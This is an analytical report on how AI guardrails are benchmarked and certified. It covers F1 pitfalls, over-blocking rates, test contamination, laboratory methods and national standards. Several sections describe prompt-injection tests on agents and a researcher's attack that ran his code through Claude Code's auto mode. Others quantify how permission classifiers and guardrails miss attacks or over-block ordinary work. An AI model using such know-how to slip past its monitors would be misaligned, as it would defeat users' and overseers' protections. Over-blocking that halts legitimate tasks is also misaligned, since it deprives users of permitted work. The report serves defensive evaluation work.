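To benchmark guardrails, a tester runs the same labelled prompts through several products and counts each product's errors. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis published such a comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrails tested. The newest of these dated from 2 June, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model, so a competitor could repeat the test. But a partner can still influence which products and datasets a tester chooses.

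Each guardrail classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Published | Prompts | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardTest | 2024 | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts, harmful and harmless |
| ToxicChat | 2023 | 5,083 | Real messages to a chatbot, mostly harmless |
| XSTest | 2023 | 450 | 250 safe prompts that use words common in unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts |

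Artificial Analysis tested the guardrails only on prompts, so the results don't measure how well a product screens a model's answers. It also had to write a policy for the guardrails that take one from the customer. It tested ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, with a policy that covered more than the four categories Google advertises.

### F1 and over-blocking

The headline score in this comparison, and in most others, is F1. It combines recall with precision, the share of blocked content that really breaks the policy:

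F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two very different products can have the same F1. Suppose a laboratory gives each of them 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 70 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 5 | 35 |
| Precision | 93% | 72% |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity separately, because a creative-writing tool would probably do better with product A and a children's service with product B.

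F1 also depends on how much of the test content is harmful. If the laboratory used 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 100, and both products kept the same error rates, A's F1 would drop to 0.64 and B's to 0.33. An F1 score therefore can't be compared with one from a different dataset, and it is a poor guide to performance on a buyer's own traffic.

Guardrails with nearly equal F1 scores can perform very differently at the threshold a customer needs. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compare the Iris classifier, developed by their employer, Reflection, with seven open models. On user requests, Iris had an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with a policy, had 88.5%. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to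 give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet that limit also lets through many harmful requests. This was the developer's own test, in English, under a policy that Iris had learned in training, so the size of its lead may not carry over to other tests.

Over-blocking varies even more. Mozilla.ai runs open-weight guardrails through a single test program and publishes the results in its documentation. Its pages on *Llama Guard*, *Nemotron Content Safety*, *WildGuard* and *Qwen3Guard* include these figures:

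| Guardrail | F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset | Harmless prompts blocked in XSTest | Harmless prompts blocked in OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.84 | 3% | 13% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (NVIDIA) | 0.82 | 26% | 67% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.82 | 1% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.80 | 13% | 81% |

XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. WildGuard blocked 1% of these prompts in XSTest and 79% in OR-Bench. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so neither figure predicts the false-block rate on ordinary office traffic. Reasonable people might also want to block some of the OR-Bench prompts.

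A guardrail's results also depend on its settings. Qwen3Guard can label content safe, controversial or unsafe, and the customer decides whether to block controversial content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version both ways on short texts. It caught 88% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones when controversial content was blocked. Allowing that content reduced the rates to 57% and 4%.

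Some comparisons avoid this choice by reporting "best mode" F1, which uses the better of the two settings for each dataset. Customers have to choose a setting in advance, so they may not be able to achieve the average of these scores. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that introduces both an AI processor and a family of guardrails, uses this measure. Llama Guard 4 trailed the paper's own 4-billion-parameter guardrail by 13 to 15 F1 points in English. But it also flagged the smallest share of harmless content of any model tested (6.8%), which some buyers would value more than a higher F1 score.

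### From one class of harm to another

Ray measured how well Llama Guard 3 detects a kind of harm it was not designed for. On a curated set of policy violations and acceptable items, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable items. Ray then used instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel booking. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the 35 injected instructions and 10% of the 97 legitimate ones. This sample is small. If the 35 were a random sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%, which is still well below 85%.

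The drop is unsurprising because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to detect 14 categories of harmful content, such as violent crime, and an instruction to transfer money fits none of them. Such an instruction may be proper when it comes from the account holder, but it is an attack when it comes from a document that a stranger wrote.

Ray separately tested whether general-purpose language models, used as guardrails, rate a request as riskier when it comes from untrusted material. The two versions in each of 123 pairs had the same instruction and proposed action, but one came from the user and the other from untrusted material. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version the higher risk score in 97% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, barely better than guessing. A guardrail can only make this distinction if the application identifies the source of each piece of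 text.

A certificate that reported the 85% without naming the class of harm would therefore mislead the manufacturing firm with the accounts assistant. If the attacks on the firm resembled those in AgentDojo, the guardrail would miss about 46% of them, three times the 15% the firm expected. The certificate would be accurate for a company worried about violent or abusive content.

Averages can also hide weak categories within content safety. At the 5% false-block limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where one rival model did better. *GuardSet-X* (2025) adds that the same risk category can mean different things in different fields. For example, a bank and a hospital could both require "no privacy violations" but need different test prompts. The paper also criticises existing benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks instead of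 established safety policies.

### Separating the guardrail from the model

A protected application may resist an attack because the guardrail blocked it or because the main model refused. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2025) describes a way to tell these apart. The company's researchers first measure the share of attacks that the model rejects alone, then the share rejected with a guardrail, and finally the share of normal prompts that the guardrail lets through. In their example, the language model Qwen 3 32B rejected about 25% of attacks alone and about 99% with a guardrail, which still let through about 99% of normal prompts.

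The design is useful because a customer whose model already refuses nearly every attack would gain little from the same guardrail. However, the "after" score measures the guardrail alone, not the guardrail and model together. LatticeFlow showed the guardrail only the attack text, without the application's own instructions, and counted its verdicts. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 attacks and a guardrail blocks 60. Together they stop 60, only 10 more than the model alone, if the guardrail blocks everything the model refuses, but they stop all 100 if the model refuses everything the guardrail misses. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so a laboratory has to run the complete system to find out which applies.

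LatticeFlow took 500 "normal" prompts from each of eight public datasets, including two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Its selection steps do not include checking that the prompts were harmless, so a guardrail that correctly blocked a harmful one would lose points.

Ray tested complete systems by having an AI agent attempt the same AgentDojo tasks with and without a guardrail that inspected every tool call, 949 times in each condition. The stricter of two guardrails cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but did so by blocking 78% of all tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

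In the office tasks, which made up 560 of the runs, no attack succeeded even without the guardrail. The guardrail blocked 85% of tool calls in these tasks and cut the completion rate from 26% to 16%, so the customer would have had a much less useful agent with no measured benefit. In a second run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail. Another 5 succeeded only with it, because the agent changed its approach after a block. The agent was a small model that completed few tasks even without the guardrail, and a stronger one might respond differently.

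### Other languages

Most of these results are for English. In the *Exstill* comparison, Llama Guard 4 fell further behind in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and that the gap depended on the type of harm. Protection was weakest against attempts to bypass the safeguards and strongest for intellectual property. The study tested language models' own refusals, so it is indirect evidence about separate guardrails.

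Guardrail scores can depend on the language of the policy as well as the language of the conversation. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work with native speakers who evaluated AI answers to questions from refugees and asylum seekers. The team turned recurring failures into guardrail policies in English and Farsi, and found that guardrails gave different scores with the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an account of the underlying study, points out that many guardrails run on language models, which are inconsistent between languages.

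The guardrails also approved statements they could not check, such as whether a particular charity existed. More test prompts would not fix that, because the guardrail lacks the information it needs. Pakzad's team tried giving guardrails web search and other tools. In a session with 35 participants, the verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time, but in one case the guardrail with search caught a factual error that the one without tools had missed.

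### Long texts and conversations

Benchmark prompts are usually short, but AI office assistants also process contracts and long email threads. Chen and colleagues placed short harmful and harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to about 32,000 words. As the text got longer, the share of harmful items caught fell by 50 percentage points on average across 15 guardrail variants, while the share of safe items passed hardly changed. Llama Guard 4's detection rate for harmful items fell from 56% to 7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the least affected, falling from 84% to 69%.

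To find out why, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. The detection rate fell by only 18 points, from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmful passage being a small part of the text. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one recovered part of the loss. Wikipedia articles are unlike real conversations, so the drop in an e-mail thread could be smaller or larger. Even so, a certificate based on short prompts would be weak evidence for a customer who processes long documents, unless it stated the lengths tested.

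Tests on whole conversations can also mislead if the harmful conversations are longer than the harmless ones, because a method can then score well simply by responding to length. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared methods for scoring risk across several messages, and controlled for length with a version of the test in which every conversation had three user messages. On that version, one method ranked a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a harmless one only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method measured how far a conversation moved from its first message, and harmless conversations drift more.

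### Disputed labels

Ovalle and colleagues also tested their classifier on ten public benchmark sets, each built around a different safety policy. They asked two language models to check the labels against Reflection's policy and removed items where both models disagreed with the label, about 16% of the data. The removed labels may have been correct under the benchmarks' own policies. A vendor that filters a benchmark to match its own policy, as Reflection did openly, gets a score that competitors can't compare with their own.

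Some benchmark labels seem to be mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by the guardrail's developers, reports a review of 1,420 cases in which their product disagreed with an English benchmark. It judges that 77% of the product's apparent misses were harmless content, such as obvious exaggeration, that the benchmark had labelled harmful. It attributes only 3% of the apparent false blocks to labelling errors.

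If a product appears to miss 10 of 100 harmful items, but 77% of those misses are mislabelled, correcting those labels lowers its miss rate from 10% to about 2.5%. But the developers had an interest in this conclusion, and they reviewed only the disagreements, so they could not find cases where the product agreed with a wrong label. A certifier would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of all the labels, without knowing what the product had decided.

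### Test data that products have already seen

A classifier can do well on a public benchmark because it was trained on that benchmark or on very similar material. Mozilla.ai puts a warning next to such results, including WildGuard's F1 of 0.96 on WildGuardMix, the collection the Allen Institute used to train WildGuard. WildGuardTest, the part of that collection set aside for testing, is one of the three datasets in the Artificial Analysis comparison. Testing on data set aside this way is normal practice, but WildGuard still has an advantage over products trained on other material.

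*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrails on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, the largest drop, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. A buyer who relied on the public prompts would have chosen Qwen3Guard, although Granite Guardian was more accurate on the new ones.

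Prior exposure is one possible explanation, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also of a different, subtler kind, so they may simply have been harder. There were so few of them that each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The paper also reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but its listed sources add up to 1,545. The general finding that products did worse on new prompts is probably sound, because most of them dropped by 26 points or more, which is too much for these problems to explain.

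In an even more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports a detector that had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But the detector was built to spot prompt injections, and the 200 prompts were harmful and harmless requests, so it may have failed partly because the task was different.

Keeping test data out of training may be getting harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent base models, the general-purpose models from which developers build more specialised ones, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers that were not in their input. The study did not test guardrails, but many guardrails start from a base model, so a vendor could exclude test data from its own training and still inherit it from the base model.

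### A benchmark result on a certificate

Researchers have tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 in several of these studies, with very different results:

| Test | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray, curated violations | 85% | 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, texts of about 256 words | 66% | 8% |
| Ray, agent injections | 54% | 10% |
| Young, public and new prompts together | 22% | 3% |
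| Chen and colleagues, texts of about 32,000 words | 15% | 2% |

Any of these figures could appear on an accurate certificate if it also described the test. A benchmark is most useful to a certifier as a repeatable measurement. Anyone with the same software and data can check the result, and the vendor can rerun the benchmark after every update to see whether the product got worse. Benchmark results are much weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because adaptive attackers succeed much more often than fixed test sets suggest.

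Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* sets out rules a certifier could borrow. Its software treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label interpretation, metric, rule for setting thresholds and test program. But the product pages give the dataset version as "unspecified", so a reader cannot confirm that two scores used the same one.

A certifier would also need a rule for answers that contain no verdict. Young found that two guardrails replied to harmful prompts instead of classifying them, in 11% and 14% of responses. Chen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as an error. Mozilla.ai's software counts an unreadable answer as a block if it comes from WildGuard, Qwen3Guard or the Nemotron model. The same unreadable answer to a harmful prompt would therefore raise the miss rate under Chen and colleagues' rule and lower it under Mozilla.ai's.

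Benchmark results go out of date within months. At least two entries on LatticeFlow's July 2025 list, Lakera Guard and a detector from LLM Guard, are out of date. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety was new when Artificial Analysis tested it in June 2026. By 30 November, no provider on the model marketplace OpenRouter was still serving it, according to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*. Customers could still download it and run it themselves.

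New types of product appear too. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists five recent "decision models", which are said to offer fast, cheap classification, and warns that people use the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. By October, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) had already compared one of them with Red Hat's guardrails.

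Test sets also become less useful over time. Ovalle and colleagues removed labels that conflicted with the policy and found that many models now exceed 95% F1 on several public benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell good products apart. A certifier could easily rerun an old test on each new release, but it would also have to keep writing new prompts, have people check the labels, and keep the prompts away from vendors until the test was over.

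## Laboratory tests and certificates available to guardrail vendors today

A guardrail vendor that wants better evidence than a public benchmark provides can pay a laboratory to attack its product with new prompts, or it can enter a test against its competitors. It can also apply for a broader certificate that covers an AI agent or how the company manages AI. The vendor can show customers any of these results, but the tests and certificates cover very different things.

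### SecureIQLab's comparative test

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a detailed plan for testing competing guardrails in the same way. The Texas laboratory considered 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Check Point's Lakera. It left out firewalls built only for AI agents. The attacks follow a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, published by the software security non-profit OWASP. The plan has 32 scenarios:

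| Part of the test | Scenarios | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 8 | Prompt injection, card numbers typed by users, floods of requests |
| Output | 13 | Leaks of another user's data, harmful content, invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | Hidden instructions in documents that the application looks up |
| False blocks | 8 | Security training material, invoice numbers that resemble passwords, long contracts |

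The false-block scenarios are well chosen because they cover legitimate office work that looks like an attack, such as an analyst pasting in a malicious message to ask what it does. Like the prompts in OR-Bench, these scenarios are harder than ordinary traffic.

Some of the other scenarios also test the application around the guardrail. One checks whether the application safely encodes web code written by the model, and another checks whether it makes database queries safe before running them. A product's result could therefore depend on the application the laboratory built. In the scenario on invented citations, a filter with no access to a library or search engine has little to check a citation against.

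SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, turns on every relevant protection that is generally available, and adds no custom rules. This stops a vendor from supplying a specially tuned version, and buyers can set up the product the same way. However, vendors had notice of the test and could have changed their recommended settings beforehand.

For each attack, a product scores 100% if it blocks and logs the attack, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it logs without blocking, and 0% if it does neither. Logs are valuable to a security team that has to investigate an incident, but combining them with blocking can produce odd rankings. Suppose two invented products each face 100 attacks:

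| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked and logged | 60 | 0 |
| Blocked, not logged | 0 | 90 |
| Logged, not blocked | 40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 10% |
| Score | 70% | 67.5% |

Product A wins despite letting through four times as many attacks. The laboratory also plans to document which tests each product passed, partly passed and failed. If that record is detailed enough, readers could calculate the miss rate themselves.

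The plan also calls for weighting results by risk but doesn't list the weights. It doesn't specify how the four-step scale applies to harmless content, where blocking is the mistake. It also doesn't give the number of prompts in each scenario, so nobody can tell in advance how precise the results will be.

Before testing, vendors declare which domains they want to enter, and the final reports list any they skipped. A buyer who compares two overall scores should therefore check that both products took the same tests.

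After receiving its results, a vendor has two weeks to dispute them with evidence. The laboratory makes the final decision, retests only if it confirms a configuration error, and applies any scoring change to all vendors. Retesting protects a vendor whose product the laboratory set up wrongly, but the plan doesn't require new prompts, so a vendor that has learned which attacks got through might have an advantage the second time.

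A vendor can ask to withdraw if its product is out of scope or not generally available, or if publishing the results would not serve the public interest. The vendor can ask until the dispute phase ends, by which time it has seen its preliminary results. If the laboratory agrees after testing, it withholds the score but lists the product as "Tested, not published".

### What compliance with the AMTSO standard covers

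SecureIQLab designed the test to comply with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) standard for conducting tests. AMTSO is an industry body whose members include security vendors and testing laboratories. In its attestation, SecureIQLab promises to announce the test publicly, treat all products fairly and equally, tell participants about any known imbalance in the design, and disclose conflicts of interest and the source of its funding.

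These promises make some abuses harder, such as the winner secretly funding the test. They don't establish that the attacks are realistic or that the scoring makes sense, and a product can do terribly in a fully compliant test. The laboratory itself signed the attestation, which it made to the best of its knowledge, and the plan makes the laboratory solely responsible for the contents.

Public registration creates a record of which tests a laboratory has started. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the register entry for this test, gives a publication date of 20 July 2026, which matches the laboratory's timetable. That timetable allowed for delays. As of early December there was no sign of a published comparative report, so the plan can show how someone might compare guardrails but not which of the 18 performs well. The paperwork also has a minor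 error, as the attestation numbers the test TP158 while the register lists it as TP193.

SecureIQLab says this test was independently funded and that no vendor commissioned it, but the company sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. It also does commissioned work.

### The test that F5 commissioned

F5 hired SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails product against 19,679 attacks in ten categories. F5 states that it had no part in designing or running the test. Its web page gives results for five categories:

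| Category | Reported effectiveness |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.7% |
| Direct prompt injection | 99.3% |
| Sensitive data leakage | 99% |
| Excessive agency (an AI agent exceeding its authority) | 98.7% |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% |

The page gives no figures for the other five categories. One is apparently model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it, since F5 mentions it among the techniques tested. The page doesn't identify the rest. The omission may be innocent, because this is a marketing summary and F5 offers the full report for download. But the missing figures could change the overall result a lot. If all ten categories were the same size and the product stopped 80% of attacks in the missing five, its overall rate would be about 89%.

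The page has no false-block figure either, although a quarter of the scenarios in SecureIQLab's comparative plan cover false blocks. Without a false-block figure, a customer can't tell whether the product achieved its results by blocking a lot of legitimate work.

F5 presents the large number of attacks as a reason to trust the results statistically. If a tenth of them were direct prompt injections, and all were independent, the margin of error on the 99.3% would be only about 0.4 points. But they may not be independent, because a laboratory can produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few hundred, and the page doesn't explain how SecureIQLab made these. It also doesn't give the product's version or settings. Even if the 99.3% is accurate, the product would not stop someone who can keep trying.

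SecureIQLab has also started using AI agents, through its SOCx platform, to generate and adapt test attacks. In a press release carried by CIO Influence, its vice-president of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, argues that a platform with static test scripts will fall behind before the results come out. Adaptive tests should be closer to what a determined attacker does, but they make products harder to compare, because the product with the better score may have faced easier attacks. A laboratory could get round this by first giving every product the same fixed set of attacks and then letting the agents adapt to each product.

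### NSS Labs' questions for buyers

In March 2026 the testing company NSS Labs published two papers on evaluating AI security, written with F5, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. According to F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), the first explains the risks a company takes on with an AI system, and the second lists questions to ask vendors, warning signs in their answers, and numerical criteria for choosing a product. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that NSS Labs' framework calls for independent, adversarial testing based on real use.

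The papers are guidance, so a vendor can't be certified against them, and neither F5 nor Knowles mentions results for any named product. All three partners sell guardrails. They have seen many deployments go wrong, which makes them useful contributors, but they also helped write the criteria buyers may use to judge them.

The questions would still help a buyer. Knowles writes that they cover how a control was tested, by whom and under what conditions. On its page about the SecureIQLab test, F5 clearly identifies who ran the test but only partly explains the method and conditions. F5 wrote in March that the field still lacked broadly accepted, rigorous standards for evaluating whether such controls work.

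### No successful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user before most risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate detector scans web pages and other incoming material for instructions an attacker has planted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the mode would become the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and supported the decision with several tests.

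Anthropic commissioned one of them from a company called Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

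| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the guardrail | Attacks that succeeded with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 0.09% (average for Anthropic's latest models) | 0% |
| Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's guardrail, which cut successful attacks by about 70%, although the product as a whole did worse. A buyer choosing between the two agents would care about the last column, but a certifier assessing the guardrail separately would need a test in which the unprotected model fails more often.

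Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones, so the test shows whether attacks carry over between models. Attacks developed against auto mode itself might have succeeded more often. The laboratory also connected both agents to a browser with its own software, so the test left out safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. If only the scenarios count as independent, 72 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 4.1%. Anthropic names the versions tested and notes that OpenAI had since updated its guardrail, which is more than F5 discloses on its page about its own product.

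### Other tests of auto mode

In other tests, auto mode's miss rate was well above zero. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. People may pay less attention in a study than when their own files are at risk, but the gap is large. This kind of result is useful because it compares auto mode's 11% miss rate with the 86% miss rate of the human approval it would replace.

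The British company Apollo Research tested an Anthropic classifier by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and after Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the second set are good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the examples Anthropic had been given. A certification scheme could also hold back some attacks for retests.

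*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation, examined 253 actions arising from 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent was allowed to do were not. It found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, partly because the classifier did not check some file edits. The two rates are not directly comparable because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. But the unchecked file edits are a concern whatever the exact rate, since the classifier can't block actions it doesn't check.

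Anthropic had also reported a false-block rate of 0.4%. This is low for a single action, but an agent can take hundreds. If errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless actions would contain at least one wrong block.

### An attack outside the tested category

In late August, within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the attack ran his code on the user's machine in 60% to 80% of attempts. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, so these percentages represent three or four successes out of five. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to over 99%. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". An attacker who succeeds even once in five attempts is dangerous,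 so the exact rate hardly matters to a victim.

Rehberger's result is consistent with the commissioned test. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) at first discussed the attack as a prompt injection, then added a correction after a reader pointed out that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attacker had instead arranged the surroundings so that ordinary-looking steps led to harm. Trajectory Labs had tested indirect prompt injection, so a certificate of resistance to it would still have been accurate, even though the user would have had an attacker's program running on their computer.

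In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A guardrail's false block can therefore keep an agent from cleaning up after an attack, as well as annoy people. None of the scenarios in SecureIQLab's plan covers this, but one would be easy to add.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Its announcement had likewise warned that the mode does not eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But one Anthropic employee had made a larger claim about the 720 failed attacks. Willison quotes him as writing that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted material and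 can send information out. A test of 72 scenarios could not support that claim.

### Certificates for agents and companies

Several broader schemes cover guardrails as part of something else:

| Scheme | What it assesses |
| --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | A generative AI service |
| CAICT's evaluations | Models or products, depending on the programme |

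The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. Outside testers must test the agent at least every three months for weaknesses such as harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe tool calls, and an auditor reviews the company's other controls. Quarterly testing suits guardrails much better than a certificate that stays unchanged for five years.

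The certificate is for the agent, though. If the manufacturing firm's accounts assistant had one, the tests would have covered the assistant together with its guardrail, which is the combination the firm needs tested. But if the firm then installed the same guardrail in front of a different assistant, the certificate would not cover the new combination. The guardrail's vendor could not claim credit for the original certificate either, because the model might have refused most of the attacks without the guardrail.

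Auditors certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, by looking for evidence such as risk assessments, internal audits and a plan for dealing with problems. A company can limit its certification to particular services. In 2024, for example, AWS announced certification covering several services, including Amazon Bedrock, the platform that contains Bedrock Guardrails. A customer could easily mistake this for approval of Bedrock Guardrails itself.

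The certificate can still be useful to a buyer. Guardrail vendors change their classifiers often, and customers depend on them to test each change and respond to reported bypasses. An auditor can check whether a vendor has a procedure for this and follows it, which a laboratory that only sends prompts to the product can't do.

### China's numerical pass marks

China's GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Unlike the other schemes, it sets pass marks for both kinds of error. A provider prepares one bank of questions that its service should refuse and another that it should answer, then tests at least 300 from each:

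| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| General test of generated content | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |

A service can't pass by refusing everything, a safeguard that F5's published figures lack. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and about people's age, sex and health, subjects that a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely.

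The tests use lenient pass marks and small samples. A service that wrongly answers 15 of 300 forbidden questions just passes, but if those questions were a random sample, its true miss rate could be nearly 8%. A service with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would pass a little over half the time, so a provider with several similar question banks could improve its chances by choosing among them.

The Chinese standard assesses the whole service, so a refusal can come from the model or from a filter. Providers may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, so a pass is not necessarily an independent certificate. They use the results when they register a service with the authorities. What a pass means also depends on Chinese government policy, because the listed risks include content that conflicts with "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and privacy violations. A foreign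 company could borrow the method, but it would need to write its own questions.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, also evaluates AI, including language models through its AI Safety Benchmark. Chinese security vendors advertise CAICT evaluations of their guardrail products, which makes these evaluations the closest of the four schemes to a certificate for the guardrail itself. A buyer comparing two products that passed would also need their error rates and a description of the test content.

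### No Common Criteria profile for guardrails

There appears to be no Common Criteria protection profile for guardrails, and no public sign that anyone is drafting one. This matters most in the United States, where NIAP requires products to conform exactly to an approved profile. A vendor might be able to use an existing profile for a related type of product, such as NIAP's profile for application software, which covers how a program stores sensitive data, uses encryption and installs updates. An evaluation against that profile could uncover flaws, but it would not measure how many prompt injections the guardrail misses.

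A vendor in Europe has more freedom under EUCC. It could write a security target that claims a maximum miss rate and false-block rate on a stated collection of prompts, and ask a laboratory to check both. The laboratory and the certification body would first have to agree on how to test the claim. Until there is a shared protection profile, each vendor would choose its own prompts and pass marks, so two certified guardrails might be hard to compare, as early EAL4 firewalls were.

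## How deployed guardrails differ from the tested configuration

In SecureIQLab's comparative plan, every product runs with its vendor's recommended settings, and the laboratory sends its attacks directly to the product. After deployment, the customer may choose other settings, the vendor may replace the classifier, and some traffic may bypass the filter. A guardrail certificate would apply only to the evaluated configuration, as Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates do, so its value to a buyer would depend on how closely the installed guardrail matches that configuration.

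### What customers can change

The three large cloud services offer similar choices under different names:

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Google Model Armor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | None, Low, Medium or High | Blocks from low, medium or high severity upwards | "Low and above", "Medium and above" or "High" |
| Harmful content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content; a filter for child sexual abuse material is always on |
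| Log-only mode | Yes | With Microsoft's approval | Yes |
| Streamed text can appear before the check finishes | Optional | Optional | Depends on how the customer connects it |

"High" has opposite meanings in different guardrail products. In Bedrock it is the strictest setting, which blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. In Azure and Model Armor, "High" is the most permissive of the blocking levels. A company that moved between Bedrock and either of the other two, and kept every filter on "High", would therefore change how strictly it blocks content.

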